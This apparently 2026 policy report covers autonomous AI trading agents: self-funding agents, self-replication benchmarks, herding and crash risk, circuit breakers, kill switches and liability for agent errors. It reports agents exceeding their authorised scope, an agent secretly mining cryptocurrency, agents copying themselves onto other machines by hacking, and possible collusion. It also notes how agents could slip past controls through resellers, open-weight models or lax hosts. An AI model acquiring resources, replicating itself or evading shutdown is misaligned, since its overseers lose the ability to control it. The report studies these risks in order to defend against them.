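Agents on Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, have their own wallets and social media accounts, sell tokens to pay for computing, and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study in which some survived and others died out under real market conditions. Qu and colleagues consider most systems of this kind fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually a new memecoin. That income comes from people who buy the agent's own token, so it is closer to fundraising than to trading.

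The most detailed record is in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a study of six agents that ran on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents' only assigned task was to keep themselves going, and each model call used up part of their budget. They began with a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to stop when it ran out.

None of the agents earned enough to keep running. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep them going. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled.

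Some of the costs had little to do with model quality. Early in the experiment, an agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep because software woke it every five minutes. A trading agent on the same schedule would spend money each time it decided not to trade. The agents also struggled with phone checks and other sign-up barriers, so people opened accounts for them and fixed failures.

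An agent designed to run a business might earn more than these results suggest, because the researchers wanted to observe open-ended behaviour. An ordinary agent might also be less likely to try to earn money, because the researchers removed the original software's instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. Self-initiated activity rose steeply after they removed it, although other changes to the system probably contributed.

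Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and OpenLife all depended on people to build them and on gifts, token buyers or an allowance to fund them. No documented agent appears to have paid for its own model, server and tools from trading income alone for any sustained period. The owner of such an agent might keep quiet about it, but public trading records make it unlikely that there are many.

### What RepliBench and later tests measured

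The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the necessary skills separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and computing power, copying a model onto new machines, and keeping it there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

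AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at getting money and computing power, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

The evaluations are simplified versions of real tasks, and a real agent would have to complete many of them in sequence without being noticed. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. RepliBench also doesn't measure whether a model can keep making a profit for months. An agent may know how to rent a server but be unable to afford one, as happened in OpenLife. But the tested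 models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at these tasks.

A later experiment tested whether agents could copy themselves to other machines by hacking, which doesn't require any income. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the best success rate in tests by Palisade Research, a security group, rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The targets had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly doubts that this would work on a monitored business network, partly because copying 100 gigabytes to each new machine would be easy to notice.

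The experiment still shows that an agent could reach level 3 without passing through level 2. The agents built on Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a copy of Qwen instead. A trading agent that rents a closed model likewise can't take the model with it when it moves.

### How soon this could become a danger

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility". Wallets, rented computing, automated trading and self-updating software already exist, and some model and cloud companies accept cryptocurrency. Running costs are also falling, and MiniMax advertises its M2.5 model at about a dollar an hour in some configurations. One builder claimed on LinkedIn that an agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. If that is true, and the costs were low, the agent supported itself better by writing advertising-funded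 posts than it would have by trading with any of the published results.

Luck makes the danger greater than the average results suggest. A lucky agent with a wallet can keep its winnings and use them to pay for its own operation, even if it has no skill. About one in six vaults in the DX event made a profit. If one of their agents had controlled its own wallet and made $100,000 on one memecoin, that would have paid for 90 years of operation at $3 a day.

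An agent might also seek money or computing power without being told to. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how researchers at Alibaba discovered that an agent under development had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers and the AISI disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside their authorised scope during tests.

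Agents' poor earnings are evidence against an imminent danger. Most agents in the live tests lost money even before counting what their owners paid for the model, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents have trouble earning money in other work too. They cite the Remote Labor Index, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

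Mistakes also accumulate over long periods, because an agent often relies on its own earlier output. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes and one serious mistake per 10,000 decisions will make a serious mistake about every 35 days. Without an owner watching, the agent has to notice and repair the damage itself. Deciding less often would help, but a wrong payment address in the agent's notes could still empty the wallet at any time.

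Identity checks at banks and card companies are another obstacle, and they mean that an agent usually needs a human helper at the start. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, calls these barriers insurmountable for agents, because agents have no legal status or government documents. This is too strong, since a person can open an account and hand it over, and RepliBench includes identity checks among its tasks. Cloud companies can later shut down the agent's machines even if it has plenty of money.

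### How well the replies hold up

The first of five objections that Qu and colleagues answer is that developers wouldn't build an agent they can't control. They reply that independence makes an agent more profitable by protecting it from account suspensions. This isn't very convincing, because a developer who can't control the wallet can't count on receiving the profit. Qu and colleagues themselves expect early developers to share a wallet with their agents or take a cut, and a shared wallet lets the developer stop the agent by withdrawing the money. Their other reply, that some people will release independent agents as experiments, is more convincing. The OpenLife researchers didn't need a profit, though they kept the power to halt every agent.

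One reply to the objection that agents can't earn enough to fund themselves is that an agent needs only one profitable niche, or occasional profitable periods, and that costs will keep falling. The point about niches is right, but falling costs also help the agent's competitors. Self-funding is therefore possible, but it doesn't follow that it is likely soon.

According to the paper, cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but can't prevent them altogether, because an agent could spread across several providers and countries. But an agent that avoids the large providers may have to use a weaker model or a more expensive host, which lowers E[R] or raises C_op. Blocking only some of an agent's options can therefore bankrupt it.

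The fourth objection is that legal liability will deter people from launching such agents. Qu and colleagues respond that the person responsible may be anonymous or have lost control of the agent. That weakens laws aimed at owners, but exchanges, model providers and hosts are mostly identifiable companies, so regulators can impose duties on them instead.

Finally, they argue that even a few self-sovereign agents could do serious damage, as early computer viruses and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. This is a good reason to prepare, but the comparison is imperfect because botnets run on stolen computers, while an agent that rents its machines has to pay for them every month.

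The evidence suggests that a single agent could now plausibly pay for years of its own operation with one windfall, if someone gives it a wallet and a hosting provider that doesn't vet its customers. A growing population of copies funded by trading profits is much less likely, because the copies would compete for the same small opportunities.

### Where other companies can cut the loop

If an agent's owner has disappeared, the companies that handle its money and computing may still be able to stop it.

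| Company | What it can see | What it can block | Cost to legitimate users | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto exchange | The customer's identity, trades and withdrawals | The account, including conversion into ordinary money | Less privacy, and no access for people without documents | Exchanges with weak checks |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers between public addresses, usually without names | Its own tokens at a particular address | A mistaken freeze locks up someone's savings | Other cryptocurrencies, or a transfer before the freeze |
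| Card network or card issuer | The cardholder, seller, amount and time | A payment or the whole card | More declined payments and confirmations | A real person's card that nobody watches |
| Model provider | The account, its usage and often the text of requests | All use of its models through that account | Less privacy, and a wrongful ban can halt a business | Resellers and open-weight models |
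| Cloud host | The account, the machines it rents and their network traffic | The machines and the account | Delays for firms that rent machines automatically | Lax hosts, and sealed hardware that hides the program |

Marino and Juels explain that regulators concentrate on companies that exchange crypto for ordinary money or hold customers' keys, because nobody can generally freeze an account on a blockchain. But an agent that earns stablecoins and pays its host in them may never need an exchange.

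A stablecoin issuer can freeze an agent's coins, but first it has to learn that the address belongs to an agent that should be stopped. An agent's payment can look just like a person's. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite issuers' power to freeze them, so freezing evidently doesn't prevent all misuse. They recommend adapting fraud-detection systems to recognise agents' behaviour on the blockchain.

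Paying for an agent's operation by card offers some protection without special monitoring, because a person receives the bill. Unless the agent's profits go towards that bill automatically, the owner has to keep paying it for the agent to continue. This protection is weaker if the owner has set up automatic payments and forgotten about them.

Closing an agent's account with the model provider is probably the quickest way to stop it if it depends on a closed model. The provider doesn't need to find the agent's wallet or server, and closing one account stops every copy that uses it. If the agent reaches the model through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account and have to ask the reseller to cut the agent off. An agent that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't need a model provider, but it needs more powerful machines, which make it more visible and more expensive to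 run.

That leaves the cloud host, which can switch off a machine no matter which model it runs. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how software rents computing. Businesses also rent machines automatically, so this would produce many false alarms. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom ten are agents without an owner. A check that catches all ten but flags 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 legitimate customers.

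For this reason, a host shouldn't shut down every account that its monitoring flags. It could ask the customer whose identity it verified when the account opened to confirm that they still want the service, and suspend the account if they don't respond within two weeks. Most businesses could answer in a few minutes. A CAPTCHA couldn't replace this check, since models are getting better at solving CAPTCHAs and an agent can pay a person to solve one.

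Xu would prefer to remove these human checkpoints, because people can't supervise millions of agents and card fees make tiny payments uneconomical. Both problems are real, but a person can still hold the account while x402 handles payments of a cent or less. Monthly confirmation also takes far less time than approving each payment.

The biggest gap is that no company sees the whole loop. The exchange sees a withdrawal, the issuer sees a transfer and the host sees a paid bill, all of which look ordinary. An agent that pays on time and causes no obvious harm may attract no attention unless one of these companies receives a complaint or shares information with the others.

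### What the owner can arrange in advance

It is much easier to keep an agent at level 1 than to find it after its owner has lost control. The owner can do this with a few restrictions on accounts and tools:

- Keep the model and hosting accounts in the owner's name, with passwords the agent can't read.
- Leave model providers, cloud hosts and their resellers off the agent's list of approved payees. If it needs more computing, it can send a request to a person.
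- Give it no tool for opening accounts, renting machines or copying its own files elsewhere.
- Pay for computing one month at a time, and turn off automatic renewal.
- Tell a relative or colleague how to stop the agent if the owner dies or falls ill.

Requiring the owner to pay each month restores a final safeguard, because the agent will stop if its owner forgets about it. But it could stop at a bad time, such as while it holds a leveraged position. The software should therefore warn the owner a week before the credit runs out. If nobody renews, it should block new positions and close any leveraged ones before the agent's machine shuts down.

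## Protecting the market when many agents trade at once

An agent with sound limits can still contribute to a crash. A stop-loss order protects a share's owner by selling when the price falls to a set level. But if many agents hold the same share with stops at similar prices, the first sales push the price down to the next stops, and those sales push it down further. This can happen without any agent malfunctioning or breaking a rule. Limits on one account can't prevent it, because they don't depend on what everyone else holds.

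### How one sale sets off the next

Suppose a share trades at $100 in a thin market, where few people are waiting to buy, and each 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1. Five agents with different owners each hold 3,000 shares and have a stop-loss order. An unrelated trader then sells 2,000 shares.

| Seller | Stop | Shares sold | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside seller | None | 2,000 | $100 | $98 |
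| Agent A | $98 | 3,000 | $98 | $95 |
| Agent B | $96 | 3,000 | $95 | $92 |
| Agent C | $93 | 3,000 | $92 | $89 |
| Agent D | $90 | 3,000 | $89 | $86 |
| Agent E | $87 | 3,000 | $86 | $83 |

The stops turn a $2 fall in the price into a $17 fall. They also protect their owners less than the owners expected. Agent B's owner chose a stop price of $96 but gets an average of $93.50.

In a deeper market, the chain of sales would end early. If 1,000 shares moved the price by only 50 cents, the outside seller would have to sell 4,000 shares to reach agent A's stop. Agent A's sale would then lower the price to $96.50, which is above agent B's stop, so agent B would not sell.

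Markets tend to get thinner when prices fall. In the earlier market-making example, doubling the volatility would widen the spread from 1.69 to 2.89. Some market makers stop quoting altogether. Economists call the combination of falling prices, forced sales and disappearing buyers a liquidity spiral.

Leverage can start a spiral of selling even without stop-loss orders. A fund that promises investors twice the daily return of a share index might have $100 million of their money and hold $200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, it has $180 million of shares but only $80 million of investors' money, so it must sell $20 million of shares to return to twice that amount. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent falls in South Korean shares as evidence that such funds can amplify a decline. It also reports that hedge funds cutting their leverage amplified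 a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections. The committee doesn't blame AI agents for either episode.

Language models usually decide too slowly to sell at each step of a spiral, but ordinary software carries out their stops and liquidations in a fraction of a second. Replacing the five agents in the example with five different models would therefore change nothing once the stops were in place.

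Traders who buy after a rise and sell after a fall, as many of the DXAP agents did, make spirals worse, and others may exploit them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research showing that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such traders.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known precedent involved programs much simpler than language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

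The SEC and the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, published the official account that September. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The rule is sensible on an ordinary day, because high volume usually means there are many buyers.

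Fast trading firms bought the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund's program counted these trades as volume and sold faster. If fast traders pass 1,000 contracts among themselves, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells about 90 more, even though no new buyer has arrived.

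At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that lists the E-mini, paused trading in it for five seconds. Buyers returned and its price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because their market makers had withdrawn, and a few traded for as little as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their levels just before the crash.

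CME disputed the emphasis on the fund, pointing out that the fund accounted for less than 9% of the volume while it was selling and made more than half of its sales after the price had started to rise. Four economists with access to detailed trading records, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, concluded that the fast traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. In 2015, American authorities also accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. His orders may have weakened the market, but he had switched off his main spoofing program before the steepest part of the fall.

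The evidence fits a combination of causes better than any single one. A large sale came when traders were already nervous, and programs that were each following a reasonable rule made the fall much steeper. A language-model agent could easily receive an instruction like the fund's, and neither its owner nor its broker would see anything wrong with the instruction.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

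Language-model agents would make such crashes more likely if they tended to trade in the same direction. Two central-bank studies tested related questions, but their results are less reassuring than they seem.

Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models with experiments that economists had designed to study herding by people. In the basic version, an asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability. Traders act in turn, and each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They can also see the earlier trades, and the price reflects them.

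If the first three traders buy, the price rises to about $93. If the fourth trader's hint is that the asset is worthless, combining that hint with the earlier trades gives a value of about $84, so the trader should sell. A trader who buys anyway because everyone else has is herding.

Hansen and Lee found that the models made more rational decisions than people and relied mostly on their own hints. This suggests that AI advice could reduce the bubbles that form when people copy one another. But explicit instructions to maximize profit, which trading agents commonly have, could also lead the models to herd when copying was the profitable choice.

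A bigger obstacle to applying this result to real markets is that the experiment gives each trader a separate hint, so traders who follow their own hints will often disagree. Real agents may all read the same headline. If it is wrong and a thousand agents act on it, they will make the same bad trade without copying one another.

Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank compares language models with simple learning programs in a setting where an investment fund has to sell assets at a loss when many investors withdraw. The remaining investors bear that loss, so each investor has more reason to leave if others are likely to. The simple learning programs acted alike, while the language models disagreed with one another.

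The difference is plausible because learning programs with the same rewards tend to learn the same behavior, while language models have to predict what other investors will do, and their predictions can differ. Differing predictions make it less likely that everyone leaves at once, but also make the outcome harder to predict.

Neither study shows that language-model agents are safe when many trade at once. In the DX event, 1,544 of 3,454 agents bought the same token within an hour. They shared a model, prompt template and source of market data, so they had far more in common than investors who happen to use AI.

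Random variation in a model's answers doesn't prevent many agents from selling at once. Suppose a headline raises each agent's chance of selling from 10% to 60%, and each agent's answer is otherwise random. Nobody can predict what a particular agent will do, but among 1,000 agents, the number of sellers will rise from about 100 to about 600 almost every time.

### How much similarity matters

A standard formula shows how quickly similarity adds up. If N agents each make trades of typical size s, and the correlation between any two agents' trades is ρ, the typical size of their combined trade is:

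combined trade = N × s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

A correlation of 0 means the agents' trades are unrelated, and 1 means they always trade together. If 1,000 agents each typically buy or sell $1,000 worth of a token with no correlation, most of their trades cancel out, and the net trade is about $32,000. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about $318,000, and a correlation of 1 raises it to $1 million.

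A weak tendency to agree can move a small market when a thousand agents share it, even if it would be hard to notice in the records of two. Adding more agents won't weaken this tendency, but using different models, prompts and data might. Even then, two models can read the same news and reach the same conclusion.

If 1,000 agents have timers that all fire on the hour, their orders arrive almost together. A platform can start each agent's timer at a random moment, which spreads the same orders over several minutes and gives buyers time to respond. This is easy to do, but it doesn't reduce the total amount the agents sell.

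### What Bank of England officials have said

The Bank of England has discussed these risks in more detail than most regulators. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole British financial system. In May 2024, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

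Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026. She warned that agents which respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She thinks the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from the original ones. In her view, regulators need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

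Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically supervise every action an agent takes. She raised the possibility of safeguards, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research and didn't propose a specific rule. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, still read the speech as a possible change of approach, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

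Hall returned to the subject in his speech *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The threat to liquidity would matter most in a crash. If agents had become important market makers and all withdrew at once, even a moderate sale could start a spiral of falling prices.

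The FPC met eight days later. Its record focuses on the risk that agents, alone or together, will act against the aims of their developers and users. The committee calls for access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the AISI. It wants any intervention to be proportionate and doesn't expect to eliminate disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considered how agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even when each agent works as intended.

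Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wants understanding and testing of AI to come before regulation. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* quotes him asking for "more extensive model testing" before and after release, and for better reporting of incidents. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that he has also called for international cooperation on testing, especially with China. These remarks concern advanced AI in general, and tests of single models wouldn't reveal how thousands of agents behave together.

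Current use by financial firms partly supports this caution. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, only 2% of the 105 firms that answered in full, or about two firms, had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the survey describes only the firms that took part. Professional traders also expect agentic traders to be "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). But a survey of firms can miss agents that customers connect to their own accounts, and retail platforms can add thousands of those within weeks.

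Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denies, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Waiting is reasonable for untried safeguards, since a badly designed one can cause the panic it should prevent. It is harder to justify for trading halts, which are triggered by price moves and don't require anyone to understand the models first.

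### What each safeguard would catch

| Safeguard | What it would catch | Harm it could do | Crypto markets that never close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price bands on single shares | A sudden fall in one share | Traps sellers, and makes funds that hold the share hard to price | Only on exchanges that choose to have them |
| Market-wide halt | A fall across most shares | Traders may rush to sell before it starts | No common halt |
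| Exchange kill switch | One firm's faulty orders | Can remove orders that protect positions | Works on a company-run exchange, but usually not in token pools |
| Labels on agent orders | Nothing directly, but they help to identify herding | Others could trade against labelled agents | Wallets don't show who or what controls them |
| Stress tests with many agents | Spirals that tests of one agent miss | False confidence | Can simulate them, but nobody has to act on the results |
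| Limits on reliance on one model | Errors and outages that affect every user of a model | Pushes firms towards weaker models | Hard to enforce without labels |
| System-wide off switch | A fault shared by many agents | Removes buyers as well as sellers | Reaches only companies that regulators can command |

### Price bands and market-wide halts

After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced price bands for individual shares. Under the current rule, a large company's shares normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

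In the example with five agents, a band at $95 would have paused trading just after agent A's sale, when only agent B's stop had been triggered. If buyers had arrived during the pause and taken agent B's 3,000 shares at around $95, agents C, D and E would not have sold. If no buyers had arrived, the pause would only have delayed the fall.

Too many trading pauses can themselves disrupt a market. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders couldn't work out what some funds were worth while the shares inside them weren't trading, and the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

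Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts occurred four times in March 2020. The rule in force in 2010 required a 10% fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash didn't trigger it.

A trading halt can backfire, as it did in China. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it closed after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure, anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do so immediately. A language model that has read about trading halts might react the same way, so a simulation should test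 for this.

Frequent batch auctions, which Aldridge (2026) surveys in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, would operate all the time instead of only in an emergency. The exchange collects orders for a short period and then fills them at a single price. This reduces the advantage of speed and gives buyers time to appear, but prices take longer to reflect new information.

None of these measures covers crypto as a whole. On 10 October 2025, a new American tariff threat against China sent crypto prices down sharply, after the US stock market had closed for the weekend. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. A single exchange can pause trading, but its customers then can't sell while the price keeps falling elsewhere. There may be nobody who can pause trading in a pool of tokens on a blockchain.

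### Kill switches and labels

An exchange's kill switch works best when one firm causes the problem, as Knight Capital did. It is much less useful against herding. If 2,000 customers spread across ten brokers each sell $5,000 of the same share, no account looks faulty, and the exchange would have to block all ten brokers to stop the $10 million sale, which would also block their other customers.

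Labels would help the exchange find out what the sellers have in common, though labeling an order only as "AI" would add little. To measure herding, regulators would need to know which model and version chose the trade, which platform ran the agent, and whether a stop or a new decision produced the order. The last detail matters because different models may all use the same stop.

The FCA plans to work with industry on a framework covering agents' identity and the authority their owners give them, according to Legal 500. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) considers mandatory registration of agents. Either could provide a basis for labelling agents, but an owner who runs an agent through a browser could still pass it off as a person.

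Only exchanges and regulators should see the labels. If every trader knew that agents running the same model held a large position in a small company's shares, a speculator could push the price down until it triggered the agents' stop-loss orders, then buy the shares cheaply.

### Testing a market full of agents

The Bank of England is working on simulated markets with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In their Project Logos, language-model agents act as portfolio managers. Breeden says the aim is to find out which parts of an agent's design lead to herding. The researchers can also test whether markets would withstand herding, and whether agents could have goals that take account of the public interest.

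A useful test would repeat the same shock with different groups of agents. In one group, the agents might share a model, prompt, news source and stop level, and each further group would vary one of these among its agents. If the crash still happened when the models varied but not when the stop levels did, regulators would know that limiting any one model's share of the market would not prevent it.

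The simulated buyers are the hardest part of the test to get right. A test that assumes buyers will always step in after a 5% fall will make the agents look safer than they are, so testers should include runs in which market makers widen their spreads or leave.

### Limits on reliance on one model

The formula for combined trades gives a rough estimate of how much using different models could help. Suppose trades by agents with the same model have a correlation of 0.3, and trades by agents with different models have a correlation of 0.05. If 1,000 agents switched from one model to an even mix of five, the average correlation would fall to about 0.1, and their typical combined trade would shrink by about 42%. If the correlation came entirely from shared news, mixing models would not shrink the combined trade.

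Using a variety of model providers also means that an outage at one affects fewer agents. When a provider has an outage, every agent that depends on it stops making decisions, leaving the agents' positions with only their automatic exits. The FPC notes that recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft disrupted many firms at once. British regulators can supervise critical suppliers to the financial industry, but the committee expects these powers to address only some of the risks from advanced AI.

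A strict cap on each model's market share would be hard to enforce and might force some owners to use a model that makes more mistakes. A more practical rule would require large platforms to report which models their agents use and to have a tested backup for when one fails.

### A switch for the whole market

Breeden's idea of a market-wide switch for faulty models depends on knowing that faulty models are to blame, which is hard to establish quickly. The official account of the Flash Crash took almost five months, and people still dispute it, but the switch would have to work within minutes. If it responded to a fall in prices instead of a diagnosis, it would do much the same as an ordinary trading halt.

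Switching off only the agents could also make a crash worse. Suppose that in the five-agent example, agents place half of the bids. Without those bids, every 1,000 shares sold would lower the price by $2 instead of $1, and the outside sale alone would take it to $96. If agents A and B's stops were still active, both would trigger at once. If the switch cancelled the stops too, the owners would lose their protection during the crash.

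The usual rule for a single account, which allows only orders that reduce its positions, would be harmful here because most agents in the example own shares. They could still sell, but agents without shares could not buy. A market-wide switch would need to block both purchases and sales, or restrict sales at least as tightly as purchases.

Bank Underground describes a different kind of switch, which would cut agents off from payment systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe. This could restrain an agent that pays its own bills, but it is poorly suited to a crash, because an agent with money already in its trading account can keep selling.

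A kill switch has a better chance of working if it covers only one version of a model. If a provider released a faulty update, exchanges and brokers could block new orders from that version while everyone else continued to trade. Orders would need labels identifying the model version, exchanges and brokers would need to rehearse the block regularly, and a person would have to decide what to do with the agents' existing positions and stop orders. The block wouldn't stop an agent that runs its own copy of the model and trades directly on a blockchain.

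## Deciding who answers for an agent's trades

Limits and trading halts reduce losses, but some bad trades will still happen, and under the contracts brokers now offer, the customer nearly always bears the cost. American and British regulators hold firms responsible for the AI they use themselves, but haven't settled who is responsible when a customer connects an agent from another company.

### Following one mistaken order

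Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into a separate account and tells an agent to buy $500 worth of shares in a small drug company. Each share costs $18. The agent's order tool has a field called "amount", and its description doesn't specify dollars or shares. The model enters 500, and the broker buys 500 shares for $9,000. The next morning the company announces that a drug trial has failed, and the price falls by 40% to $10.80.

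The customer has lost $3,600. The purchase the customer wanted would have lost $200 anyway, so the mistake cost $3,400.

Four parties contributed to the trade. The customer let the agent trade without approval. The model's developer supplied a model that guessed when it could have requested clarification. The company that built the software connecting the model to the broker wrote the unclear description. The broker accepted an order for 90% of the account without checking that the customer wanted it.

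The customer owns the shares, so the customer bears the loss unless someone else has a duty to pay. The broker will cite its terms, which put the risk of the agent's trades on the customer. AI developers' consumer terms have commonly capped the developer's liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the customer paid over the previous six or twelve months. For someone who pays $20 a month, a year's fees would be $240, or 7% of the cost of the mistake. If the software maker gives its code away under a typical open-source licence, the licence excludes all liability.

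A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but suing over $3,400 can easily cost more than the customer recovers, especially if the customer has to prove whether the model or the field description caused the error.

### What customers accept at five companies

Finder, a financial comparison site, reviewed the public disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

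| Service | What the customer accepts | Protection the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | All risk from the agent's trades; Robinhood doesn't control, supervise or audit connected agents | A separate account and a notification for each trade |
| Public Agents | Sole responsibility for judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
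| SoFi Composer | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of departing from the strategy's logic | The customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading, based on output that may be wrong or incomplete | A separate sub-account with caps on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull's MCP server | Sole responsibility for checking orders and watching positions; Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions | No separate account in the disclosures Finder reviewed |

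Webull has since added a confirmation step to its hosted server, which would have given the customer a chance to notice the 500 shares. A $1,000 cap on trade size at Coinbase would have blocked a similar mistake with a token. Robinhood's notification would have arrived after the purchase, but a customer who read it promptly might have sold before the bad news.

Robinhood's support staff can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. Here, the comparison would show that the customer asked for $500 worth of shares, which would help prove the mistake but wouldn't oblige Robinhood to pay for it.

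The terms are similar, although the products differ. Customers bring their own agents to Robinhood and Webull, while Public and SoFi supply the software that turns a strategy into trades. Because they supply the software, Public and SoFi can't easily call it the customer's own tool, so they rely more on the customer having approved the strategy.

Coinbase Advisor, a separate product, is a registered investment adviser with a fiduciary duty, so it must put the customer's interests first. It needs the customer's approval before it acts, and Coinbase still leaves full responsibility for the trading with the customer.

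### Why investor insurance doesn't pay

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit, protects customers of American brokerage firms when a firm fails and customers' assets are missing. According to Finder, it covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. It doesn't cover falls in an investment's value or claims about bad advice.

In the example, the broker is solvent and the account contains all 500 shares, so nothing is missing. Even if the broker failed the next day and the shares disappeared, SIPC would try to return the shares or their value at that time, about $5,400, so the customer would still bear the cost of the mistake.

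### Whether the agent is the customer's own tool

Brokers can reasonably argue that they shouldn't have to pay for outside agents' mistakes. The customer chooses the model, writes the instructions and can disconnect it at any time. If the model orders 500 shares when the customer asked for $500 worth, the broker sees only the order. Brokers also accept orders from customers' fixed-rule programs without paying for the bugs in them. If they had to pay whenever a model misread an instruction, more of them would probably block outside agents, as Schwab has, even for careful customers.

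A broker designs the connection agents use, decides whether trades need approval by default and sees each order before execution. It may also encourage customers to hand over more of their trading. Finder quotes Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, as telling CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent". A customer could reasonably expect a company with that goal to check for an order as large as $9,000 in a $10,000 account.

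Under American law, the wording of a broker's disclaimer matters less than whether the agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. If the law treats the agent's choice as the broker's recommendation, a disclaimer offers little protection, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules. If the law treats the choice as the customer's own decision, the duty doesn't apply, with or without a disclaimer.

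### What Congress asked the SEC

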